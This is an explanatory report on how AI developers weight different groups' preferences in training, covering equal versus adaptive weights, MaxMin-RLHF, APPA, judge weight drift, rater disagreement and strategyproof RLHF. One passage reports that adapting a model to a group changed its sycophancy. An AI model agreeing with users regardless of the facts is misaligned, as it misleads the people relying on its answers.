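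Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors on choices between chatbot answers made by 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. When the model maximised total welfare, some annotators ended up worse off than if it had chosen at random. Floors limited this harm to the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. How much average welfare to give up for the worst-off annotators is a value judgment that can't be derived from the data.

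The model's developers can still use measured welfare to check each person's score in the weighted sum, u_i, but it gives them no similar way to correct that person's weight. If they predict that Sam will lose 0.3 and he loses far more, they have misjudged his preferences and should correct his score.

### When groups want different things

The premise that equal weights do nearly as well as the best weights rests on the flat maximum, meaning that performance changes little as weights move away from the best ones. When the weights combine people's preferences, how far this holds depends on how strongly those people's scores are correlated.

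Suppose two groups score a set of candidate answers, and a developer standardises the scores so that each group's have the same variance. One rule gives the groups weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a general formula for the correlation between two such totals. For these weights it simplifies to

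√[0.5(1 + r) / (0.58 + 0.42r)]

where r is the correlation between the two groups' scores.

| Correlation between the groups' scores | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
| −0.8 | 0.64 |

If the groups like mostly the same answers, the choice between the two rules hardly matters. When the correlation between the groups' scores is −0.8, the scores largely cancel in the equal-weight total, but with a weight of 0.7 the total starts to follow the heavier group. At a correlation of −1, equal weights leave every answer tied, and even a weight of 0.51 makes the total rank all the answers as the heavier group does.

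Predictors in a forecast seldom conflict as much as people's preferences can, because forecasters choose predictors for their connection with one outcome. Groups of people have no such reason to agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared four datasets and found that when people allocated kidneys or donated food, they differed mainly in how strongly they felt. On chatbot answers and trolley problems, which ask whom to save in an accident, they also differed in the direction of their preferences. The choice of weights is therefore likely to matter more for chatbot answers than for kidney allocation.

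Even groups with similar overall tastes can conflict over the answers a developer must choose between. McClelland argues that the case for equal weights comes from predicting the value of every option, whereas a decision-maker only has to pick the best one. People can reject a dominated option without help, because it is worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Among the remaining options, an improvement in one respect usually comes with a loss in another, so scores on different respects tend to be negatively correlated.

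*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) reports a simulation by David Seaver that shows the size of this effect. Seaver compared options on five qualities and treated a very unequal set of weights as the true one.

| Weights compared with the true ones | Correlation over all 1,000 options | Correlation over the 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
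| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Less unequal, but in the correct order | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Nine of the ten correlations between qualities were negative among the undominated options. Stillwell and Edwards also give the example of a car buyer who puts weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on four qualities. Once four dominated cars are removed from the original eight, the best remaining car scores 78.7 points by those weights. Equal weights would select a car that scores 65.1 by the buyer's weights, a loss of 17 percent.

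These weights apply to qualities instead of people, but the arithmetic is the same. A dominated answer is then one that some people like less than an alternative and nobody likes more. Suppose a language model generates hundreds of candidate answers and many are incoherent. Everyone dislikes those, so the groups' scores will be strongly correlated over the full set, but they could be negatively correlated among the few good answers still in contention. If so, a developer who looked only at the full set might mistakenly conclude that the weights don't matter.

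McClelland found, as did Stillwell and Edwards, that weights in the right order avoid most of the loss, and both papers recommend this compromise. It is harder to use when combining people's preferences. A car buyer can easily say which quality matters most, but a developer would have to rank groups of people by importance, which is the judgement in dispute.

### Dropping a forecaster and dropping a person

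Forecasters can drop people whose judgments add only noise or nearly duplicate someone else's. The people left out have no grounds for complaint, because the purpose was to predict the outcome.

A developer who removes people whose preferences seem redundant changes what the combination is supposed to represent. Suppose three residents independently want the same policy and a fourth wants another. An algorithm designed to find new information may treat the three as redundant, because any one of them would reveal their shared view. But the policy affects all three, and removing two would turn a three-to-one majority into a tie.

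In forecasting, negative weights can be useful for cancelling shared errors. But if a person had a weight of −0.33, the reward would rise whenever the model served them worse. An answer that harms that person and benefits nobody could then receive a higher reward, which violates Harsanyi's Pareto premise. Accuracy gives no general reason to exclude negative weights, so the reason to exclude them here must be that the weights stand for people.

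### The Denver police bullets

The best-known case of a public body using equal weights to settle a dispute over values took place in Denver. In 1974 the city's police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it said often failed to stop people from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused far worse injuries. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

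The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated questions of value from questions of fact. They first asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet, which gave them three qualities: how well it stopped someone from returning fire, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each quality without deciding how much each quality should count. The policymakers couldn't agree on that, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three equally.

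The resulting bullet stopped people more effectively than the one then in use and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the chief had recommended. Hammond and Adelman report that the city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Adelman later concluded that policymakers should make value judgements and technical experts should make factual ones.

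Dawes presents the case as a success for simple weights, but points out that only eight bullets were undominated, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of those eight. McClelland reanalysed the ratings of 80 bullets on two qualities, stopping effectiveness and low risk of serious injury, and found that only three could rank first under a weighted sum. For example, a bullet that scored 0.4 on both qualities would be undominated by two others that scored 1 and 0, and 0 and 1. But it could never rank first, because its weighted average would always be 0.4 and one of the other two would always average at least 0.5.

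The weights mattered even with so few candidates, because the three bullets were very different and the two qualities had a correlation of −0.98, according to McClelland.

| Weight on stopping effectiveness | Winner's score for stopping effectiveness | Winner's score for low risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights on these two qualities, the city would choose the bullet in the middle row. If the right weight on stopping effectiveness were 0.7, that bullet would be worth 0.45 and the best one 0.70, so the city would get only 65 percent of the available value.

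The choice of bullet also depended on what counted as one quality. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together. Giving each of the three qualities a third of the weight therefore puts about two thirds on what is nearly a single quality and one third on stopping effectiveness. On McClelland's figures, the safest bullet and the middle one tie when stopping effectiveness gets one third of the weight. Weighting two qualities equally instead of three could easily have led to a different bullet, just as splitting or merging groups reverses the choice between X and Y.

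The agreement in Denver is therefore weak evidence that equal weights were correct. The new bullet was better than the old one on every quality the policymakers had named, so each side had a reason to prefer it whatever weights it favoured. Developers can justify a proposal that improves on the current system for everyone without using weights, but they need weights to choose among several such proposals, or when every proposal leaves some group worse off.

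The case is better evidence for separating facts from values. The experts' ratings could, at least in principle, be checked against how well the bullets stopped people. If the experts had disagreed, the city could have tested the bullets and given more weight to whoever had predicted the results best, but no test could have shown which policymakers deserved more weight.

### What noise can still justify

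The premise about estimation transfers best from prediction to preferences, because learned weights vary from sample to sample even when no set of weights is correct. This variation can change what a model does.

Suppose a developer decides to weight groups A, B and C by their true shares of the population, which are 55, 25 and 20 percent. Policy Y then beats policy X by 0.62 to 0.61. If the developer estimates the shares from a random sample of 100 people, X will win in more than a third of such samples, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. With 1,000 people, X will still win about 15 percent of the time.

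Choosing X by mistake makes group C 0.6 worse off and group A 0.2 better off, yet it lowers the weighted total by only 0.01, which a forecaster would consider harmless. Small errors in a forecaster's weights make the forecast slightly worse for everyone who relies on it, whereas errors of the same size in preference weights can decide which group gets the policy it wants, even when the weighted total barely changes.

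A developer can measure this noise without a criterion, for example by estimating the weights repeatedly from different random samples of the same annotators and counting how often the winning answer changes. If it changes often, that is a good reason to collect more data or to stop estimating the weights.

That argument supports fixed weights, but they need not be equal. Forecasters can justify choosing equal weights over other fixed weights because outcomes have repeatedly shown equal weights to be close to the best. Without a criterion to check them against, nobody can say whether equal weights are accurate.

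The flat maximum can still help in a more limited way. McClelland suggests listing the undominated options and finding the winner under every set of weights that someone might reasonably defend. In the public-service example, X wins only if A's weight is more than three times C's. If none of the people involved would defend such a ratio, they can adopt Y without agreeing on exact weights. If some would, more data on the groups' preferences won't settle the matter. The developer needs a reason why A should or should not count more than three times as much as C.

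## What experiments on AI training show

A developer might justify raising group C's weight by saying that the model already serves C badly. Treating every group the same in training doesn't guarantee that the model will serve them equally well. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups. They used the same training budget for each group, but the models moved closer to some groups' opinions than to others'. Researchers who favour adaptive weights try to close such gaps by giving more weight to the groups the model serves worst.

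### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) took this idea to its limit. The method fits a separate reward model for each group without needing to know in advance who belongs to which group. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at every step of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise only that group's reward. That group has a weight of 1 and every other group has a weight of 0, until a different group has the lowest average reward.

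Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two groups of simulated users, with GPT-4 choosing answers according to each group's tastes. They first fitted a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 percent of the larger group's choices but only 42 percent of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

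They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters and compared its answers with the untrained version's. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer when judging by the tastes of the second group, which is the smaller one in the first column of results.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, sizes 10 to 1 | One reward model, equal sizes | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
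| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Making the groups equal in size, which gives each group the same weight, raised the second group's win rate by 7 to 8 percentage points. MaxMin-RLHF added another 8 points for the first pair but only 2 or 3 for the others. The test used 50 prompts, so a gap of 2 points is about one prompt. Besides their weights, the methods in the last two columns differ in their number of reward models, because MaxMin-RLHF uses two instead of one. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test a plain average of the two reward models, which would have shown how much the worst-group rule contributed.

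*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the same goal to DPO by raising a group's weight when the language model fits that group's comparisons badly. According to Srewa and colleagues, the paper also includes a simpler version that corrects only for differences in group size.

Worst-group training has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF's training is unstable because it balances competing objectives, and computationally intensive because it fits several reward models. Srewa and colleagues add that updating the model for one group at a time discards useful information in the other groups' scores.

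### How APPA updates its weights

Srewa and colleagues designed APPA so that every group keeps some influence throughout training. Their setting is federated, which means that each group's data stays with the group. A central server runs the language model, sends its answers to the groups and receives only their scores. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The language model answers a batch of questions, and each group scores every answer from 0 to 1.
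2. The server checks how similar the groups' scores are. If they are nearly alike, it uses a plain average as the reward and skips the next step.
3. Otherwise, the server calculates each group's weight from h, a running average of the scores that group gave in earlier rounds.
4. The server combines the groups' scores into a reward for each answer and trains the language model on it.
5. The server updates each running average, which becomes 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's average score in this round.

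The weights in step 3 come from a reversed softmax:

weight of group g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ e^((1 − h_k)/0.1), adding over all groups k

A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for larger numbers. Using 1 − h in place of h gives the larger weights to groups with low scores. A running average that is 0.1 lower multiplies a group's weight by about 2.7. The divisor of 0.1, called the temperature, controls the strength of this effect.

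Suppose groups A, B and C have running averages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their weights are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If C's scores average 0.75 in the next round and the other groups' stay the same, C's running average rises to 0.63 and its weight falls to 0.60. Because the running average changes slowly, one unusual batch can't move the weights very far.

APPA multiplies each group's score by the group's weight, raises e to that power, averages the results and takes the logarithm. This favours the groups with large weights a little more than an ordinary weighted sum would. In the example, if the groups score an answer 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a small increase in C's score raises the reward about 10 times as much as the same increase in A's, compared with about 7 times in a weighted sum.

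The similarity check in step 2 uses an index that equals 1 when all groups give the same score. APPA switches to a plain average when the index reaches 0.99, which for a single question means the standard deviation of the groups' scores is about a tenth of their mean. An earlier version of the rule, which Srewa and colleagues tested in 2025 on one model and one survey, switched at 0.9, which allows a standard deviation of up to a third of the mean. In one of their experiments, which scored answers by cosine similarity, the index was already 0.97 before training on the groups' scores began. The adaptive rule was therefore probably a plain average from the start, which would explain why the two rules gave almost identical results.

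### APPA's results

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on two collections of survey questions. GlobalQA has 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, and each country counts as a group. OpinionQA has questions put to Americans, who are grouped by characteristics such as party, religion and income. In one task, the model estimated what share of people would choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity. The model gave a single answer to each question, and each group's score measured how closely that answer matched the group's preferences.

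The researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 2 and 3 billion parameters. They compared APPA with a plain average and with the minimum rule, which uses the lowest group's score as the reward. The table shows the worst-group scores on the ranking task.

| Survey | Model | Before training on groups' scores | Plain average | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA | Gemma, 2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
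| GlobalQA | Llama, 3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| GlobalQA | Qwen, 0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| OpinionQA | Gemma, 2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| OpinionQA | Llama, 3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| OpinionQA | Qwen, 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline result, a 28 percent improvement over plain averaging, comes from the first row. Part of that improvement recovered performance lost earlier, when the researchers first fine-tuned the original Gemma model on the majority's answers and its worst-group score fell from 0.434 to 0.329. APPA's final score was about 6 percent above the original model's.

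Most of the other gains were smaller. On GlobalQA rankings, APPA raised the worst-group score by 17 percent for Llama and 22 percent for Qwen. On OpinionQA rankings, the gains over averaging were between 2 and 10 percent, and for two of the three models no rule lifted the worst-group score above its starting point. When the models estimated shares instead of ranking options, APPA beat averaging by 2 to 4 percent for Gemma and Llama on both surveys, and by 15 percent for Qwen on GlobalQA.

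APPA's clearest loss was on OpinionQA when Qwen estimated shares, where its average score across groups was 0.780, compared with 0.823 for the minimum rule. Srewa and colleagues suggest that such a small model may not have responded strongly enough to the changing weights. The minimum rule also had slightly better worst-group scores in the last two rows of the table. But when Gemma estimated shares on GlobalQA, the minimum rule's worst-group score was 0.808, slightly below the 0.812 from plain averaging and well below APPA's 0.843.

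These scores measure how closely the language model matched predictions of people's preferences, rather than preferences collected directly from people. Many countries had answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues used another model, PluralLLM, to predict each group's preferences from a few examples of its answers. They used these predictions both to reward the language model in training and to score it in the test. If the predictions were wrong for a group, APPA would train the model towards opinions the group's members don't hold.

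All the questions were also multiple-choice, which makes it easy to measure how closely an answer fits a group. It is less clear how a group should score longer answers, which Srewa and colleagues leave for future work. Matching a group's opinions more closely may also have side effects. Zhao and colleagues found that adapting a model to a group changed its sycophancy (its tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts), and that the changes differed between groups.

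### Weights set during scoring

APPA's weights follow a formula that anyone can inspect, but when developers ask a language model to judge an answer that affects several people, the weights may never be written down. The model might give a holiday plan 7 out of 10 without showing how much weight it gave to the traveller who can't walk far or the one who wants to see every famous sight.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested whether such judges treat the same people consistently. They took five real requests for group travel plans and made versions of each for two, three, five and eight travellers. For each version they wrote a good, a medium and a poor plan, 60 plans in all. They then rewrote each plan 55 ways, keeping the itinerary and facts the same. Some rewrites discussed the travellers in a different order, some moved the evidence that one traveller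 had lost out, and others changed only the wording or layout.

A consistent judge would give a plan the same score regardless of the order of the travellers. In one plan for three people, changing the order raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale. Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same result when it scored the same text twice, so the new order must have caused the two-point difference.

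Across three judges, the variance in scores for good and medium plans rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. The variance fell for poor plans, probably because their scores were already close to the bottom of the scale.

To isolate the effect of the weights, Zheng and colleagues asked Gemini to score each traveller's satisfaction and give each traveller a weight. They calculated the plan's total with those weights, then again with equal weights and the same satisfaction scores. The table gives the variance across rewritten copies of the good and medium plans. Its last row uses fixed unequal weights from their method, DecompR.

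| Weights on travellers | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 | Growth from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the judge for each copy | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.58-fold |
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.20-fold |
| Fixed and unequal | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.18-fold |

Equal weights gave steadier totals, but the difference was small until there were eight travellers. Each figure is based on only ten plans, so the exact growth rates could easily change with a different set of requests.

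### Why drift matters when satisfaction differs

Weight drift is a change in the weights although the people and the question are the same. Zheng and colleagues model the judge's total as

total = Σ (w_i + η_i)(u_i + δ_i) + ε

Here w_i is the weight that traveller i should have and u_i is their true satisfaction. The judge gets the weight wrong by η_i and the satisfaction wrong by δ_i, and ε stands for any other error in the total. If the three kinds of error are independent of one another and average zero, and the judge's errors about different travellers' satisfaction are also independent, the variance of the total is

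Σ w_i² Var(δ_i) + Var(Σ η_i u_i) + Var(ε) + an interaction term

The first part comes from misjudging satisfaction and the second from weight drift. The interaction term covers cases where the judge gets both the weight and the satisfaction wrong.

Weights always add up to 1, so if one traveller's weight rises, someone else's must fall. This shift doesn't change the total when everyone is equally satisfied, but it has a growing effect as their satisfaction diverges. Suppose two travellers have equal weights and the judge drifts to 0.6 and 0.4. If both have a satisfaction of 7, the total stays at 7. If the first has 9 and the second has 5, the total rises from 7 to 7.4, and if they have 10 and 2, it rises from 6 to 6.8.

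When every traveller's weight drifts by a similar amount, the second part becomes

n²/(n − 1) × Var(η) × Var(u)

where n is the number of travellers, Var(η) is the variance of the drift in one person's weight and Var(u) is the variance of satisfaction between travellers. The first factor is 4 for two travellers and about 9 for eight. But more travellers don't always mean more trouble, because each person's weight is smaller in a larger group and may drift less.

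Zheng and colleagues compared the shifts caused by weight drift with the standard deviation of the totals across rewritten copies. Drift moved the total by an average of 2.6 percent of that standard deviation with two travellers and 14 percent with eight. With eight, the shift was at least 38 percent in one copy out of twenty. In one plan for five travellers, Gemini gave extra weight to the two least satisfied, which lowered the total by 0.69 points.

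Drift nevertheless explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variance in the totals. With eight travellers it explained about 5 percent, but switching from the judge's weights to equal ones reduced the variance by a quarter, so most of that reduction must have another cause. Equal weights minimise Σ w_i², so more of the errors cancel when the judge overestimates some travellers' satisfaction and underestimates others'. If the judge gives one traveller a weight of 0.5, half of any error about that person enters the total. Simple averages do well in forecasting partly for the same reason.

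Unstable totals matter because training compares them. Zheng and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is unrelated to the group robust method above. The model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one of eight answers is truly a standard deviation better than average. If the judge's errors have the same variance as the real differences in quality, training correctly makes that answer more likely 86 percent of the time. If the errors have twice that variance, the figure falls to 78 percent. These calculations assume independent, normally distributed errors, and Zheng and colleagues expect real judges to do worse.

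### Fixed weights based on difficulty

DecompR sets the weights before anyone scores a plan, so rewording the plan can't change them. Zheng and colleagues draw on bargaining theory to argue that people who give up the most by travelling with the group instead of alone should have priority. Calculating this would require a separate ideal plan for every traveller, so DecompR instead estimates how hard each person is to satisfy. Each person's score adds up their strict requirements, their milder preferences, which count for less, and a term for conflicts with other travellers. A softmax then turns these scores into weights.

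Their example has three travellers and uses illustrative numbers, with satisfaction measured from 0 to 1.

| Traveller | Requirements | Difficulty | Equal weight | DecompR weight | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 strict, 2 mild | 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 mild | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| C | 2 strict, 2 mild | 3 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The plan scores 0.72 with equal weights and 0.55 with DecompR's weights. The lower score alone doesn't affect training, because only comparisons between plans matter. Suppose another plan gives all three travellers a satisfaction of 0.65, so that it scores 0.65 with either set of weights. The first plan would rank higher with equal weights, but the second would rank higher with DecompR's.

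Choosing between them means deciding whether a traveller with many strict requirements should count seven times as much as one with none. Zheng and colleagues accept that their weights may not be uniquely correct, but claim an advantage in that the weights stay the same from one plan to the next and people can audit them.

They also trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on 6,000 travel requests, using four ways of calculating the reward, and tested the resulting models on 650 new tasks. In the "direct" method, the judge gives one overall score. The "rubric" method combines scores for qualities such as credibility and timing, and the "checklist" method combines yes-or-no checks.

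| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| Direct | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| Before this training | 6.17 | 48.1 |

DecompR did best on both measures and was the only reward that improved fairness. But no model was trained with equal weights on the travellers, so the comparison doesn't show that unequal weights are better. The paper's appendix lists only the same four rewards.

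DecompR also scores satisfaction differently from the other three. It assesses each traveller separately and relies mainly on facts that software can check, such as prices and opening times. A subjective checklist determines at most 20 percent of the score. These more reliable satisfaction scores could account for much or even all of the improvement.

Steadier rewards didn't guarantee better training. In the earlier test with Gemini, as the group grew from two travellers to eight, the variance of rubric scores rose 1.18-fold and that of direct scores rose 3.5-fold. Yet the model trained on direct scores reached higher group utility. A rubric can give consistent scores but miss how well a plan suits each traveller, because it scores the plan's general qualities.

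Zheng and colleagues say that DecompR's advantage grows on harder tasks. Its lead over direct scoring in fairness did grow, from 3 percent on easy tasks to 11 percent on hard ones, but its lead in utility shrank from 11 to 6 percent.

### Keeping or removing disagreement

Developers also change people's influence when they decide how to handle conflicting ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers to questions about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity. For each quality, most answers had at least two raters who disagreed.

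The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO, handling disagreement in five ways. The table shows how much each method changed the toxicity score of the models' answers, compared with no training.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
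| Use the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The two methods that used every rating did best, with no clear difference between them. Some of the gaps between methods may reflect the amount of data. Keeping every rating provided 5,475 ratings for training, while requiring full agreement would have removed about 85 percent of the answers. But averaging reduced toxicity much more than using only the first rater's rating, even though both give one rating per answer. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Averaging also cancels some of the noise in individual ratings, which would help even if every rater had the same values.

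The researchers also trained models on one demographic group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Even shifting all the weight from men to women had less than half the effect of keeping every rating instead of taking the majority's, which lowered the score by 0.084. The average can hide larger differences on particular questions, but weighting by gender seems to have mattered less here than how the researchers handled disagreement.

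Weights on groups also do not resolve disagreement within each group. A developer who gives women and men equal weight still has to decide what to do when women disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Keeping every rating also gave more influence to groups with more raters. Conservatives make up 19 percent of the raters in the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which describes them as underrepresented. The researchers removed about a quarter of the people they first recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating throughout. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. Two human experts checked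 its scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85 percent of the time.

### Different measures of success

Srewa and colleagues found an advantage to changing weights, while Zheng and colleagues found a disadvantage. The two results are compatible because the learned weights had different targets and the experiments measured success differently. Srewa and colleagues judged a rule by whether it raised the score of the worst-served group, and Zheng and colleagues by whether it gave the same plan the same score however someone worded it. Ali and colleagues looked for lower toxicity and didn't measure how well the trained models served each group.

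In the three-traveller example, the plan's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.55 if A's weight rose from 0.33 to 0.67. If the weight rose because someone moved A to the top of the page, the change would be an error, since nothing about the travellers is different. If it rose because the model had served people like A badly for many rounds, the change would be the correction that APPA is designed to make. The two scores alone don't show which of these happened.

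The weights also change at different times. APPA calculates them from earlier rounds and uses the same ones for every answer in a batch, so two answers to the same question are compared under the same weights, apart from the small adjustment in APPA's formula. The judge in Zheng and colleagues' experiment could change the weights from one copy of a plan to the next, so its comparisons mixed differences in the plans with differences in the weights. Their evidence is a reason not to let weights vary between answers being compared, but it doesn't show that updating weights between rounds is harmful.

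None of these experiments shows whether equal weights would have trained a better model than carefully chosen unequal ones. Srewa and colleagues compared equal and adaptive weights in training but didn't test fixed unequal ones. Zheng and colleagues compared equal weights with fixed unequal ones but measured only how stable the scores were. A direct test would train the same model separately with each of the three kinds of weight, using identical satisfaction scores, and then ask people in each affected group to rate the results.

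## How weights can be manipulated

Ratings from the affected groups help only if they are honest, and anyone who knows how a developer will combine the ratings may have a reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count, which standard RLHF follows, can give annotators such a reason. Participants can misreport their preferences or act in ways that raise their own weight. Organisers can steer the result by choosing whom to ask and what to ask, even if everyone answers honestly.

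*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites two real examples of people misreporting for their own benefit: weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast, and crowdworkers who falsely claim the background or experience that a better-paid task requires.

### Exaggerating a preference

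Suppose five people say how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average is 50. If the person who wants 30 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 44, which is closer to what they want. If the scale had no limits, they could report −70 and bring the average to exactly 30.

All five people here have equal weight, so equal weights don't prevent misreporting, but they do limit its effect. Exaggerating by 30 points moves the average by 6 points with a weight of 0.2, and by 15 with a weight of 0.5. In a group of a thousand people with equal weights, even a lie that spans the whole scale moves the average by only 0.1 points.

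The median resists this kind of lie. It is also 50 in the example, and it stays at 50 if the first person reports 0. If they report 100, it rises to 60, which is further from what they want. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add that the median has a kind of majority support, because one majority thinks it is not too high and another thinks it is not too low. They conclude that it performs reasonably well overall, though imperfectly.

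The median removes the reason to lie only under certain conditions. People must be choosing a single number, and each person must like a result less the further it is from their favourite. The protection can disappear when a developer takes the median score of each competing answer and picks the highest:

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
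| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Q wins, although rater 1 prefers P. If rater 1 gives Q a score of 0, Q's median falls to 0.2 and P wins.

Medians, like averages, can also contradict one another when questions are linked. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion.

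### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies misreporting in RLHF. In its model, each of k people labels n comparisons that the developer has chosen. A person's reward for an answer is the sum of the answer's features, each multiplied by that person's coefficient for that feature. A dishonest person labels the comparisons as if their coefficients were different. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward, counting everyone equally. A method is strategyproof if honest labelling serves each person at least as well as any lie, whatever the others do.

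One of their examples has two people, two answers and two features, which this report calls detail and caution. The first person cares only about detail and the second only about caution.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Reward, person 1 | Reward, person 2 | Honest total | Total after person 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

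When everyone reports honestly, answer a has the highest total reward. But if person 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, their reported reward for a falls to 0 and b wins. Person 1's true reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while person 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, one liar can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which an answer has a feature nobody cares about, and the liar pretends to care about it intensely. If everyone else's preferences are mild, the lie outweighs all of them together, and the average reward can drop almost to zero.

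Making a method strategyproof can also make its results worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method for k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which the only strategyproof voting rules without randomness are dictatorships if three or more options can win. A dictatorship always follows one fixed voter. Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. The shared choice has a total value of nearly 10, but a dictatorship picks one person's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. The limit also applies to methods that use randomness, but the loss could be much smaller among people who mostly agree.

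Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate set of coefficients to each person's comparisons, with a margin of error around it.
2. Take the median of each coefficient across people, for every combination of values within the margins.
3. Score each candidate model by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians.
4. Choose the model with the highest score.

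The most a person can gain by lying is provably proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person labels. Quadrupling the comparisons per person therefore halves this limit. The shortfall from the best average reward has two parts, which grow with √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of people. Adding people shrinks the first part but increases the second, so if the number of people doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

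These guarantees hold only if the model can vary each feature independently of the others. It cannot do so in the example above, where answer b gains detail only by giving up caution. The result about average reward also requires the median coefficient to be close to the mean. Suppose three people have a coefficient of −0.1 for some feature and two have a coefficient of 1. The mean is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the method would avoid a feature that the equal-weight average favours, even if the two people did not exaggerate how strongly they want it.

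Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two strategyproof rules that ignore how strongly people feel. Under the first, people vote on each question the model will face, and the model gives the winning answer. This avoids the theorem's restriction because each vote has only two options. The second, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer has already estimated everyone's preferences, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues also deal with errors in those estimates.

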